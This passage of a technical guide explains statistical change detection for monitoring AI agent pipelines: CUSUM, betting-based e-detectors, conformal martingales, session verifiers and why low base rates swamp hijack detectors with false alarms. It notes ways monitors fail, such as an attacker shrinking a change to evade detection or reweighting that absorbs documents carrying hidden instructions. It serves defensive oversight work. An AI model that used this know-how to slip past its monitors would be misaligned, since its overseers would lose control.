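$$\ell(z_t) = \log\frac{f_1(z_t)}{f_0(z_t)}.$$

The log-likelihood ratio is positive when the value fits the changed distribution better. If both densities are normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean is 0 before the change and $\delta$ after it, the log-likelihood ratio simplifies to $\delta(z_t - \delta/2)$. Adding these ratios and resetting the sum to zero whenever it falls below zero is the same as running CUSUM with $k = \delta/2$, except that every number is $\delta$ times as large.

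The general rule works for any pair of distributions:

$$W_t = \max(0,\; W_{t-1} + \ell(z_t)).$$

The operator doesn't know when a change might have begun, so $W_t$ uses the start date that makes the evidence for a change strongest, with zero as the value for no change so far.

How fast the evidence grows depends on the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, the average log-likelihood ratio per observation after the change:

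$$D = \mathbb{E}_{f_1}\!\left[\log\frac{f_1(Z)}{f_0(Z)}\right].$$

For a shift of $\delta$ standard deviations in the mean of a normal distribution, $D$ is $\delta^2/2$. For the weakened filter, $D$ is about 1 per day, so a typical day's count multiplies the odds that the filter has weakened, relative to no change, by about 2.7. Evidence from independent sessions adds up, so each of the day's 20,000 sessions contributes about 0.00005 to $D$.

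The same quantity can help an operator choose which signal to monitor. In the earlier example of a filter that misses half of one category, the category's own chart gains about 1.5 units of evidence a day, compared with 0.06 for the total.

### What theory proves about CUSUM

Page designed CUSUM to be practical, and the proof that it was optimal came later. A proof first needs a definition of the best rule. No single rule has the shortest delay for every possible change point, so Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, judged each rule by its worst case. Lorden's criterion looks for the alarm time $\tau$ that minimises

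$$\sup_{\kappa}\;\sup_{\text{histories}}\;\mathbb{E}_\kappa\!\left[(\tau-\kappa)^+ \mid Z_1,\ldots,Z_\kappa\right]$$

among all rules with an average run length of at least $\gamma$ when nothing changes. Here $\kappa$ is the last observation before the change, and $(\tau - \kappa)^+$ is the delay, counted as zero if the alarm came earlier. The expression is the average delay for the least convenient change point after the least convenient history.

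CUSUM's average detection delay is longest when the data before the change leave the sum at zero, so the six-day figure for the weakened filter is a worst-case average. If the sum were at 2 when the filter weakened, the alarm would come about two days sooner.

Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, outline Lorden's proof that CUSUM is nearly optimal for large $\gamma$. It treats CUSUM as a collection of simpler tests:

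1. At every observation, start a new test that adds up the log-likelihood ratios from then on and raises an alarm if its total ever reaches $\log\gamma$.
2. If nothing changes, each test has at most a $1/\gamma$ chance of ever raising an alarm.
3. Lorden showed that the first false alarm from the whole collection then takes at least $\gamma$ observations on average.
4. The first test to raise an alarm does so at the same moment as CUSUM, because $W_t$ is the largest of the tests' totals.
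5. After a change, a test's total grows by $D$ per observation on average, so it needs about $\log\gamma/D$ observations to reach $\log\gamma$.

Lorden also proved that no rule with the same average run length can do better than this in the limit. The result is the standard formula

$$\text{detection delay} \approx \frac{\log(\text{average run length})}{D}.$$

Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, strengthened the result by proving that CUSUM is exactly optimal under Lorden's criterion, not just in the limit, provided that the threshold gives exactly the required average run length.

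For the weakened filter, the formula gives $\log(465)/1.01$, or 6.1 days. The close match to Siegmund's figure is partly luck. For a shift of half a standard deviation, the formula gives 49 days, although a well-tuned pair of CUSUMs takes only about 30. The formula works best for comparisons. For example, making false alarms ten times rarer adds about $2.3/D$ observations to the delay, and halving a normal shift roughly quadruples the delay.

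The optimality result depends on the criterion. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) calls Lorden's measure pessimistic because it assumes the worst data before the change. The paper also reports that, for a given false-alarm rate, the Shewhart chart is optimal for detecting a change on the first observation. An operator who needs to stop a large data theft on its first day may care more about the chance of immediate detection than about the average delay.

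Another close competitor, the *Shiryaev–Roberts* rule, adds the likelihood ratios for all possible start dates instead of using only the largest. Bartroff and Tartakovsky cite a comparison in which CUSUM was faster when the change came soon after monitoring began, and Shiryaev–Roberts was faster when it came late.

### Assumptions that agents violate

The optimality proofs assume that observations are independent, that the distributions before and after the change are known, and that the change is sudden and permanent. Agent pipelines often violate all of these assumptions.

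Dependence between successive values causes the most obvious problem. Bourazas applies a CUSUM with a nominal average run length of 200 to data in which each value has a correlation of 0.5 with the previous one, and the actual average run length is 38. With a correlation of −0.5 it is 743, which means fewer false alarms but slower detection. Charting prediction errors instead would largely avoid this distortion, but the signal would soon fade, as in the weekday example.

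The operator estimates the distribution before the change from the baseline period but has to guess the distribution after it. If only the size of the shift is unknown, the operator can use Lorden's method, which tries every possible start date and shift size at each step and uses the combination that best fits the data. For normal, binomial and Poisson data, among others, this is also nearly optimal for large $\gamma$, but it requires much more computation than CUSUM's single running total. If the form of the distribution is also unknown, the operator needs the methods of the next section.

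A compromise may also come and go. If the filter is weak only every other day, the average shift halves and CUSUM takes about 19 days instead of 6. Xie allows for behaviour that keeps changing after the change point, which a single $f_1$ cannot describe. The delay formula also treats the size of the change as fixed. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2026) shows that the formula fails if an attacker makes the change smaller as the operator makes false alarms rarer.

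CUSUM is still useful despite these problems, but an operator should treat 465 days as a design figure and check it by running the rule on past data or realistic simulations.

### Bernoulli CUSUM for rare events

Daily counts work poorly for rare events. Suppose that in one of every 10,000 sessions on the invented pipeline, the agent reads customer records and then emails a new address. That is two sessions a day on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.4. The lower three-sigma limit is below zero, so no count can fall below it. The upper limit is 6.2, so seven or more events in a day raise an alarm, which happens by chance about once every 221 days. Raising the threshold to eight lengthens that interval to about 912 days, and because counts are whole numbers, no threshold gives an interval in between.

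A *Bernoulli CUSUM* updates after every session instead. Let $y_t$ be 1 if the event occurs in session $t$ and 0 if not. To detect a rise in the event's probability from $p_0$ to $p_1$, the operator computes

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + y_t - k), \qquad k = \frac{\log\frac{1-p_0}{1-p_1}}{\log\frac{p_1(1-p_0)}{p_0(1-p_1)}}.$$

This is the binomial CUSUM that Bourazas describes, with one session per observation. To detect a tripling of the event rate, from 0.01% to 0.03% of sessions, the operator sets $k$ to about 0.000182. Each event adds almost 1 to the sum, and the allowance subtracts about 3.6 a day. Two events a day are too few to keep the sum from falling, but six make it climb by about 2.4 a day.

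With $h = 5.6$, a false alarm occurs about once every 370 days, and a tripling takes 2.1 days to detect on average. The daily chart that requires eight events would take 3.9 days. The Bernoulli CUSUM can also react within the day. If six of these sessions occur within an hour, the sum passes 5.6 on the sixth, while a daily chart could not signal until midnight.

Lorden's simple threshold is much too cautious here. Its $\gamma$ is measured in observations, so 370 days becomes 7.4 million sessions. The threshold $\log\gamma$ is then 15.8 in units of evidence, or $h = 14.4$, and detection would take about six days. An operator should find $h$ by simulation instead.

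Updating the CUSUM after each session helps little when a change is small. It would detect the weakened filter only slightly sooner than a daily CUSUM tuned to the same shift, because both use the same total evidence. But if the filter stopped blocking altogether, two hours without a block would be conclusive, since there are normally about 17 blocks in that time.

### Charting several signals together

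Most operators will chart more than one signal. Twenty independent pairs of CUSUMs, each with a false alarm every 465 days, would together produce a false alarm about every 23 days. Raising $h$ from 5 to 8 lengthens that interval to about 480 days, but detecting a one-standard-deviation shift in a single signal then takes about 16 days instead of 10.

Separate charts can miss unusual combinations of values. Say the operator runs a second filter on every session, and the two filters' daily block counts have a correlation of 0.8. One day the main filter's count is 1.5 standard deviations below average and the second filter's is 1.5 above. Neither count is unusual alone, but the combination is, because the two counts normally rise and fall together.

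A *Hotelling* chart combines the signals into one distance from normal:

$$T^2 = (x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu).$$

Here $x$ is the list of the day's values, $\mu$ the list of their baseline averages, and $\Sigma$ the matrix of their variances and covariances. In the example, $T^2$ is 22.5. If the counts are normally distributed, a value that high occurs by chance on about one day in 77,000, while a limit of 11.8 would give one false alarm every 370 days. The basic chart uses only the latest day, but weighted-average and CUSUM versions can detect smaller changes.

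A combined chart is less useful when only one of many signals has changed. With twenty signals, $T^2$ averages 20 on a normal day, and a shift of three standard deviations in one signal raises the average only to 29. The limit for one false alarm a year is about 42, so the combined chart would usually miss a shift that a separate chart would detect within days. A $T^2$ alarm also leaves the operator to work out which signals caused it. It is therefore better to combine a few signals that normally move together and keep separate CUSUMs for the rest.

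## Detection rules for text and other data of unknown distribution

CUSUM scores each observation by its likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the observation fits the changed distribution than the normal one, so the operator needs a formula for both. A bell curve is close enough for daily block counts, but nobody can write down the probability of every email an agent might send, before or after a compromise. *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017) cites these strong assumptions about both distributions as a reason to look for other methods. The main alternative replaces the likelihood ratio with a bet.

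### Testing by betting

Suppose the operator of the invented pipeline thinks a compromise would make the agent's emails pushier. A language model reads each email and answers one question: does it press the recipient to act quickly? Normally, 20% of emails do. An imaginary bettor now stakes money on the share having risen. Let $\hat f_t$ be 1 if email $t$ is pushy and 0 if not. The bet's return is the result minus its normal average,

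$$r_t = \hat f_t - 0.2,$$

which is 0.8 for a pushy email and −0.2 for any other. If the bettor uses a scaling factor $\lambda$ of 0.5, each email multiplies the money by $1 + \lambda r_t$, which is either 1.4 or 0.9. If nothing has changed, the average multiplier is $0.2 \times 1.4 + 0.8 \times 0.9 = 1$. The game is fair, so the bettor cannot expect to gain. If 70% of emails become pushy, the average multiplier rises to 1.25 and the money grows quickly.

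A bettor who starts long before the compromise will usually have lost almost everything by the time it happens. After 300 normal emails, less than 1% of the original stake typically remains. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, solve this by staking one new unit of money at every step. The total, $M_t$, follows a simple recursion:

$$M_t = (1 + M_{t-1})(1 + \lambda_t r_t), \qquad M_0 = 0.$$

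The table follows ten emails, with the compromise starting at email 5.

| Email | Pushy? | Multiplier | $M_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| 2 | No | 0.9 | 1.71 |
| 3 | Yes | 1.4 | 3.79 |
| 4 | No | 0.9 | 4.31 |
| 5 | Yes | 1.4 | 7.44 |
| 6 | Yes | 1.4 | 11.82 |
| 7 | No | 0.9 | 11.53 |
| 8 | Yes | 1.4 | 17.55 |
| 9 | Yes | 1.4 | 25.97 |
| 10 | Yes | 1.4 | 37.76 |

If the operator has set the alarm at 1,000, it will come about 16 emails later.

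### Why the alarm threshold guarantees an average run length

The operator raises an alarm when $M_t$ reaches $1/\alpha$. Call the time of that alarm $\tau$. By then the bettor has staked $\tau$ units, one per email. No rule for when to stop can make a fair game profitable, so with no change present the expected total is at most the expected amount staked:

$$\mathbb{E}[M_\tau] \le \mathbb{E}[\tau].$$

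Since $M_\tau$ is at least $1/\alpha$ when the alarm sounds, $\mathbb{E}[\tau]$ must also be at least $1/\alpha$. With a threshold of 1,000, the average run length is at least 1,000 emails. Shin and colleagues call any non-negative process that satisfies $\mathbb{E}[M_\tau] \le \mathbb{E}[\tau]$ for every stopping rule an *e-detector*. The proof assumes only that the game is fair, so it doesn't require a formula for the distribution of emails.

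Raising the threshold delays detection only slightly, as with CUSUM. If the operator checks 100 emails a day and wants at most one false alarm a year on average, the threshold is 36,500. In the example, raising the threshold to this level delays the alarm by about 18 emails.

CUSUM also has a betting version, which tracks the most successful single stake instead of the total. Shin and colleagues recommend using the total when the operator cannot work out a tighter threshold for CUSUM, because at the same threshold the total never raises an alarm later than CUSUM does.

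The game may also lose the bettor money on average while the agent behaves normally, which lets the operator define normal as a range, such as "at most 20% pushy", instead of an exact figure. Shin and colleagues demonstrate this with eight seasons of results from the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team. They define normal as an average points difference of −1 or worse. They assume only that no game's margin exceeds 80 points, so they do not have to model how margins vary from game to game. Their rule, set to run for an average of at least 1,000 games before a false alarm, raises an alarm in the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had rejoined the team.

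The observations don't have to be independent, but the game must be fair given everything seen so far. If pushy emails come in runs for harmless reasons, a bettor can raise the stake after each one and make money even though the agent isn't compromised. Autocorrelation can therefore cause extra false alarms here too.

### Learning what to bet on

The email example works only if the operator guesses correctly that a compromise would make emails pushier. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, explain that a narrow measure is sensitive to the expected change but may miss others, and that broadening it to cover more changes makes it less sensitive to each. Their bettor revises its guess as data arrive, so it doesn't have to choose in advance.

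Before each new item, the bettor does the following:

1. It turns all past items into numbers, such as embeddings.
2. It estimates when a change most likely began.
3. It trains a classifier to distinguish items before that point from items after it.
4. It bets that the classifier will score the next item higher than a normal one.

The game stays fair because the bettor fixes the classifier before seeing the next item. But the operator now needs the classifier's average score on normal data, and no one knows it. Zhou and colleagues estimate it from a *calibration set* of $m$ normal items that the bettor never trains on:

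$$r_t = \hat f_t(X_t) - \bar f_t.$$

Here $X_t$ is the new item, $\hat f_t$ is the current classifier and $\bar f_t$ is its average score on the calibration items. Because this average is an estimate, the average run length is guaranteed to be at least $1/\alpha$ only in the limit as $m$ grows. The proof also assumes that items are independent.

In simulations with 2,000 unchanged streams per setting, the average run length met its target in almost every setting. The main exception was the setting with 10 calibration items and a target of 10,000. The experiments therefore used 30 items.

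Thirty calibration items may be too few for a particular operator. Each simulated stream drew its own calibration set, so the average doesn't show how an unlucky set performs. If the operator in the email example calibrates on 30 emails and finds three pushy ones, the estimated rate is 10% instead of the true 20%. About one set in eight has three or fewer. The multipliers become 1.45 and 0.95, so the bettor gains 5% per normal email on average, and a false alarm comes after roughly 100 emails instead of at least 1,000. A bettor who keeps changing the guess may be less affected by such an error, but a few hundred calibration items would be safer.

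### Restaurant reviews, birds and clinical notes

Zhou and colleagues compared several versions of the bettor. One used embeddings, and another used a language model to propose yes/no questions about what might have changed, such as whether a review mentions the restaurant's atmosphere. An ensemble averaged the two detectors, which is valid because an average of e-detectors is also an e-detector. The fixed monitors measured distance from normal data or similarity to a direction chosen in advance.

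| Data | Change | Fastest monitors |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | Mentions of atmosphere rise from 52% to 88% | Proposed questions, then ensemble |
| Bird photographs | Yellow bills rise from 17% to 64% | Ensemble, then proposed questions |
| Bird photographs | White crowns rise from 30% to 95% | All adaptive monitors, about equal |
| Clinical notes | Vendor updates the model | Ensemble and embeddings |

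Adaptive monitors had the shortest detection delays on all three datasets at the same nominal false-alarm level. Designing a fixed monitor for a change known in advance did not always help. One that used a written description of reviews about atmosphere was still slow, probably because the description's embedding did not match how the real reviews had changed.

The clinical notes came from an AI scribe that drafts notes for doctors to edit at the University of California, San Francisco. The vendor had updated its model and disclosed little beyond the date. The researchers monitored the doctors' edits from the 60 days before and the 60 days after the update. The proposed questions showed that doctors deleted less unnecessary material after the update, which matched what rheumatologists reported. The operations team found these questions more useful than an unexplained alarm.

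This is a realistic test of an unexplained change by a vendor, but an easy one, because the update affected every draft and the researchers drew notes at random from before and after it, which removed most of the dependence between neighbouring notes. In the other experiments, the changed attribute rose by at least 36 percentage points.

A compromise that affects only a few sessions would be much harder to detect. If it makes 1% of all emails pushy, the share of pushy emails in the example rises from 20% to 20.8%. A bettor with $\lambda = 0.5$ would then typically lose money despite guessing correctly, because the stakes are too large for such a small advantage. Even with the best stake, doubling the money would take about 3,500 emails.

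Cost is another limitation. Monitoring one stream of up to 250 clinical notes with proposed questions cost a median of $13.59, or at least 5 cents per note. At that rate, monitoring all 20,000 daily sessions in the invented pipeline would cost over $1,000 a day, so an operator would probably monitor only a sample.

### Conformal test martingales

Another way to make the game fair is to bet on ranks. The operator scores how unusual each message is, for example by its distance from typical messages in embedding space, and compares each new score with earlier ones. The *conformal p-value* is the share of all scores, including the new one, that are at least as high as the new score, with ties broken at random. If three of 99 earlier messages score higher than the new one, its p-value is between 0.03 and 0.04.

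If all the messages come from one unchanging distribution, the new message is equally likely to have any rank, so its p-value is uniform between 0 and 1, whatever that distribution is. Unlike the guarantee from Zhou and colleagues, this holds exactly for a comparison set of any size. It also holds for *exchangeable* data, meaning every ordering is equally likely.

A bettor can now stake money on the p-values. One simple bet multiplies the money by

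$$1 + \epsilon(p - 0.5),$$

where $\epsilon$ is −1 to bet on small p-values, 1 to bet on large ones and 0 to sit out. A p-value of 0.035 with $\epsilon = -1$ gives a multiplier of 1.465. The running product is a *conformal test martingale*. The *Simple Jumper* strategy in *Retrain or not retrain* (2021) splits the money equally among the three bets and moves a little between them at each step, so it can adapt if the direction of the change was unclear at first. In one experiment there, three such martingales started rising sharply soon after the change and reached about $10^{70}$.

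With a single starting stake, the chance that the money ever reaches 100 times the stake is at most 1% if nothing changes, which is a stronger guarantee than an average run length. However, late changes take longer to detect because the money shrinks before the change. Adding a new stake at each step, as before, replaces this guarantee with one on the average run length.

Each message normally joins the comparison set after being tested, which keeps successive p-values independent. However, the set gradually absorbs a change, as a moving baseline does. If the set starts with 100 clean messages, half of it is compromised after 100 compromised messages have joined. Starting with thousands gives the bettor more time to detect the change.

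*Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) describes nonconform, a software package that implements several of these martingales. The paper presents them as a complement to looking for unusual single observations, since they test whether the stream as a whole has changed.

### Allowing for an expected change in traffic

An ordinary conformal martingale also raises an alarm when users start asking for different things. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) develops a weighted version that tolerates such changes. It separates each record into an input and an output, which for an agent could be the user's request and the agent's actions.

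Suppose web research on the invented pipeline rises from 20% of sessions to 40%, and email falls from 80% to 60%. The weighted method counts each earlier research session $0.4/0.2 = 2$ times and each earlier email session $0.6/0.8 = 0.75$ times. The comparison set then has the same mix as current traffic, so the extra research does not make the p-values unusual. If the agent starts to behave differently on the same kinds of request, the p-values still shift and the money grows. In practice, a classifier estimates the weights from the inputs.

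A second martingale monitors only the inputs. When its value rises, the reweighting begins. If the main martingale still raises an alarm, the inputs may have changed too much for reweighting to work. An alarm with no sign of changed inputs suggests that the relation between inputs and outputs has changed.

Prinster and colleagues tested this on image classifiers by brightening some of the images. When fewer than half of the images were mildly brightened, the ordinary martingale quickly raised an alarm but the weighted one did not. The weighted martingale did raise an alarm when 70% of the images received the strongest brightening.

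On three tables of ordinary data, the weighted version detected harmful changes about as fast as the unweighted one, so its advantage is fewer unnecessary alarms. Both were much faster than a betting test that tracked the model's errors directly. On medical spending data, the weighted version took 116 observations and the error-tracking test took 537, with the same 1% limit on ever raising a false alarm. With the average run length controlled instead, the advantage nearly disappeared on two of the three datasets.

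The operator has to decide carefully what counts as input, because the choice affects security. If retrieved documents count, the method may treat a wave of documents containing hidden instructions as a harmless change in traffic and adapt to it.

### Sequential tests within one session

Operators can use the same mathematics to test a single session while it is running. Many already have a *verifier*, a model that scores each of the agent's steps. If they stop the session whenever a score falls too low, the chance of a false alarm grows with every step.

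Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, turn these scores into a bet that the session will fail. After step $t$, a classifier estimates the probability $\hat g_t$ that the session will succeed, given all the scores so far. If a share $\hat\pi$ of sessions normally succeed, the evidence of failure is

$$M_t = \frac{1-\hat g_t}{\hat g_t} \cdot \frac{\hat\pi}{1-\hat\pi}.$$

$M_t$ estimates how many times more likely the scores are in a failing session than in a successful one. If 80% of sessions normally succeed, $M_t$ is 4 when $\hat g_t$ has fallen to 50% and 16 when it has fallen to 20%.

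If the classifier's probabilities were exact, an alarm when $M_t$ reaches $1/\alpha$ would flag at most a share $\alpha$ of successful sessions. They are only estimates, so the method instead records the highest $M_t$ in each of a set of real successful sessions and chooses a threshold that few of these values exceed, with a margin for sampling error.

With the paper's error split, this step requires at least 116 successful sessions to limit the false-alarm rate to 5%, 765 to limit it to 1%, and 10,230 to limit it to 0.1%. On a pipeline with 20,000 sessions a day, even a 1% rate could mean nearly 200 false alarms a day. The classifier also needs examples of failed sessions.

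Sadhuka and colleagues tested three agents on six sets of maths and general questions. On HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents, they allowed a false-alarm rate of up to 40%. E-valuator caught 78% of failing sessions and had a false-alarm rate of 31%. The raw verifier caught 84% but flagged 60% of successful sessions. A single threshold on the verifier's scores, calibrated the same way as E-valuator's, caught only 36%.

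*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) found much less difference between E-valuator and a calibrated threshold. E-valuator caught the largest number of unsafe conversations in one dataset of attempts to misuse a model, while the threshold caught the most in another. The threshold also raised alarms earlier on all the datasets.

The two papers measure detection speed differently. Schirmer and colleagues average the delay only over the failures each method catches, so a method looks slower if it also catches difficult cases late. Sadhuka and colleagues average over all failing sessions, and in their tests E-valuator stopped failing sessions sooner.

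Verifier quality probably matters more than the choice between these rules. When Schirmer and colleagues replaced a trained verifier with the model's own token probabilities, the share of wrong answers caught fell from over 90% to about 50%, at a false-alarm rate of about 30%. Neither paper tested hijacked agents. To detect hijacking, an operator would need a verifier that scores signs of hijacking and, to train E-valuator's classifier, a set of known hijacked sessions.

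### When betting is worth the complexity

Betting offers no advantage if the operator already knows which yes/no event to count and how its rate would change. Suppose an event normally occurs with probability $p_0$ and the operator wants to detect a rise to $p_1$. The best scaling factor is

$$\lambda = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_0(1-p_0)},$$

and the multiplier $1 + \lambda r_t$ is then exactly the likelihood ratio used in the Bernoulli CUSUM. An operator with a long, clean history can also find a tighter threshold for CUSUM by simulation, which shortens the delay.

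Betting is more useful when the history is too short to set a threshold or the size of the change is unknown. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) monitored a language model that grades another model's answers by having it repeatedly score the same 200 answers, which people had already rated. Partway through, Li replaced the grader with another version, which changed the average scores by at most 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1.

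| Method | False alarms in unchanged streams | Detected the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Standard significance test, repeated at every score | 75% | 73% |
| Page–Hinkley, a relative of CUSUM | 8% | 8% |
| Betting | 3% | 97% |

The repeated test failed because each new score added another chance of a false alarm. Page–Hinkley needed 60 unchanged streams to set its threshold, whereas the betting test needed none. On a second dataset, Page–Hinkley detected 40% of the changes and the betting test detected 83%. Tuning Page–Hinkley to smaller changes might have narrowed the gap.

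Betting-based tests still need a trustworthy baseline. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) applies such a test to a model server that may be compromised. Its guarantee holds only if the calibration data come from a period when the server was known to be clean. The prompts, model, hardware and serving software must also stay the same, so the test has to be recalibrated for every release.

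For most pipelines, it makes sense to start by counting the events that would do the most harm and to add a betting monitor on a sample of the agent's messages. The counts can also detect compromises that don't change the agent's text, such as postmark-mcp.

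## Setting alarm thresholds when attacks are rare

A threshold low enough to catch most attacks usually flags some harmless sessions too, and on a busy pipeline these false alarms can far outnumber the attacks. The invented pipeline's session detector flags 80% of hijacked sessions and 5% of ordinary ones. If an attacker hijacks 40 of the day's 20,000 sessions, the detector flags 32 of them and 998 of the 19,960 ordinary sessions, so only 3% of its 1,030 alerts are for hijacked sessions.

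### Precision and the base rate

That 3% is the detector's *precision*, the share of its alerts that are true. It depends on the *base rate* $\pi$ (the share of sessions that are hijacked), the true-positive rate (TPR, the share of hijacked sessions flagged) and the false-positive rate (FPR, the share of ordinary sessions flagged):

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi\,\text{TPR}}{\pi\,\text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}}.$$

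The same relation is simpler as a ratio:

$$\frac{\text{true alerts}}{\text{false alerts}} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{\text{TPR}}{\text{FPR}}.$$

The pipeline has one hijacked session for every 499 ordinary ones, and the detector is 16 times as likely to flag a hijacked session as an ordinary one. It therefore raises 16 true alerts for every 499 false ones, a precision of 3.1%. Catching every hijack would raise precision only to 3.9%, whereas halving the false-positive rate would raise it to 6%. For half the alerts to be true, the false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.16% while the detector still caught as many hijacks.

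Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, first made this argument about computer security. Axelsson's example was a small office network that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be true. If it raised 100 false alarms a day, about 2% of all its alarms would be true. Axelsson found no experiments on how security staff respond to false alarms, but studies of industrial plants suggested that most operators lose faith in an alarm well before half of its alerts are false.

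Nobody knows the base rate for AI agents. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed hidden or visible instructions to AI models on 9,676 pages, or about one in 124,000. In its tests, models obeyed such instructions at most 8% of the time, and about 1% or less when the page kept its structure. Suppose the invented pipeline's 4,000 daily research sessions each read ten random pages. The pipeline's agents would encounter an instruction about every three days and, at the 8% rate, obey one about every 39 days.

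This estimate could be much too low for a particular company. The search looked for known phrases, so it would have missed unfamiliar wording, and it didn't cover email or private documents. An attacker who targets one company can also send its agent hundreds of messages in a day. The estimate could also be too high, since many of the instructions came from site owners trying to keep bots away. An operator should therefore calculate precision for several base rates instead of relying on one.

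### What AUROC leaves out

Test sets usually contain far more attacks than real traffic. *StepShield* (2026) reports that 60% of an LLM judge's alerts were true at a base rate of 8.1%, which it calls realistic. The judge caught 95.4% of the misbehaving agents and flagged 5.6% of the others. At the invented pipeline's base rate of 0.2%, only 3.3% of the same judge's alerts would be true.

Many papers report AUROC, the ranking measure used earlier. To calculate it, researchers try every threshold, plot the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate, and measure the area under the curve. Neither rate depends on how common attacks are, so AUROC doesn't either. 97% of the invented detector's alerts are false, yet its AUROC is 0.96 if its scores follow bell curves of equal width. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) adds that the area includes many thresholds no operator would use.

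*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* audits eleven evaluations of agent detectors, in which attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test sets. None of the evaluations varied that share, and six reported no test on data from a second source. The researchers also tested several detectors on AgentDrift, a set of 12,536 synthetic sessions. They set the trained detectors' thresholds to flag 80% of the attacked training sessions, kept AlignmentCheck's own decision rule, and calculated precision for a 2% attack rate.

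| Detector | AUROC | Attacked sessions flagged | Harmless sessions flagged | Precision at a 2% attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool counts and behaviour | 0.879 | 77% | 19% | 7.6% |
| Sequence of tool calls | 0.936 | 68% | 4.5% | 24% |
| Full text of the session | 0.999 | 76% | 0% | 100% |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 70B | 0.856 | 85% | 22% | 7.3% |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.817 | 87% | 31% | 5.4% |

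The detector based on tool counts and behaviour had an AUROC of 0.879 but raised about 12 false alerts for every true one. At an attack rate of 0.1%, its precision would be 0.4%.

Precision also depends on how closely harmless sessions resemble attacks. The detector flagged 12% of plainly harmless sessions but 39% of *hard negatives*, harmless sessions that are difficult to distinguish from attacks. At the same 2% attack rate, its precision would be 11.7% if all the harmless sessions were plainly harmless and 3.9% if all were hard negatives. An operator whose agents routinely send money or delete files should probably expect the lower figure.

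The text detector's perfect precision came largely from clues in the generated data that real attackers would not leave. The token "2026" appeared in 74% of benign training sessions but in fewer than 5% of attacked ones, and many other traces of the generator's templates separated the two groups.

### New tools and new data

The researchers next hid the names of some tools during testing to imitate tools the detectors had never seen. When every tool was known, the detector that used tool counts and behaviour had an AUROC of 0.879, compared with 0.830 for the one that used behaviour alone. The two were roughly equal when about half the tools were new. When all the tools were new, the behaviour-only detector did better, with 0.830 compared with 0.787. The sequence detector dropped from first of the three to last, with an AUROC of 0.674, and the share of harmless sessions it flagged rose from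 4.5% to 74%.

The problem arose mostly because the sequence detector had not been trained on its code for "unknown tool". Randomly replacing 20% of the tool names with that code during training largely fixed it. The retrained detector flagged no more than 7% of harmless sessions at any share of new tools, and did just as well when none of the tools were new.

A threshold can also fail when the agent does a type of work absent from the detector's training data. One detector that reads embeddings, and so has no code for unknown tools, flagged 0.1% of harmless sessions in the standard test but up to 10.6% in a new type of work. It caught only 35% of attacks in banking. The operator therefore has to check each threshold on the pipeline's own traffic and repeat the check when the tools or tasks change.

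Detectors trained on AgentDrift did no better than chance on AgentDojo, a benchmark of recorded agent runs, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.52. The same designs reached 0.74 to 0.996 when trained on AgentDojo, so the attacks there were detectable. However, five fixed attack phrases appeared in 99.6% of the compromised AgentDojo runs and in none of the ordinary ones, so the higher scores may show only that a detector can recognise those phrases.

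AlignmentCheck, which needs no training on either benchmark, had an AUROC of 0.93 on AgentDojo with both Llama and Claude. With Llama, it flagged 17% of ordinary runs, which gives a precision of 9.6% at a 2% attack rate. With Claude, precision was 32% on AgentDojo but 5.4% on AgentDrift, so the higher figure may not carry over to other traffic. Meta, which developed AlignmentCheck, had already evaluated its prompt on AgentDojo, and the test included only 392 ordinary runs.

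The paper recommends that researchers state the attack rate and the mix of harmless sessions used for every precision figure, report how many test tools were new, and set thresholds without using test data. It also recommends including a simple text-based detector for comparison, because a high score from it suggests the benchmark is too easy. A buyer can ask a vendor for the same information.

### Counting a weak detector's alerts

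Few teams could read 1,030 alerts a day to find 32 hijacked sessions, but counting the alerts takes almost no work. On a clean day, the invented detector raises 1,000 alerts on average, with a standard deviation of about 31. The 40 hijacks add 30 alerts rather than 32, because the detector would have flagged two of those sessions even without the hijacks. This raises the daily count by about one standard deviation. With the settings used earlier, the CUSUM detects a shift of that size in ten or eleven days on average.

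By then the attacker has hijacked more than 400 sessions, and the chart can't show which ones. But the team now has good reason to search the alerts, and a random sample of 100 would contain about three true alerts.

With $n$ independent sessions a day, the shift in standard deviations is about

$$\sqrt{n}\;\pi\;\frac{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}{\sqrt{\text{FPR}(1-\text{FPR})}}.$$

A larger pipeline therefore gets a stronger signal from the same detector. With 80,000 sessions a day and the same base rate, the CUSUM would take about four days, although precision would still be 3%.

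This method requires a very steady false-positive rate. If a new feature raises it from 5% to 5.15%, the detector produces 30 extra alerts a day, as many as the attack does. If the daily count varies twice as much as it would if sessions were independent, detection takes about 40 days.

Four hijacks a day would be very hard to detect. They would add three alerts a day, a tenth of a standard deviation, which would shorten the average time to an alarm from 15 months with no attack to about a year.

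### Using a stricter threshold

Raising the detector's threshold can help the people reading alerts and also improve the chart. The table assumes 40 hijacks a day and an invented detector whose scores follow bell curves.

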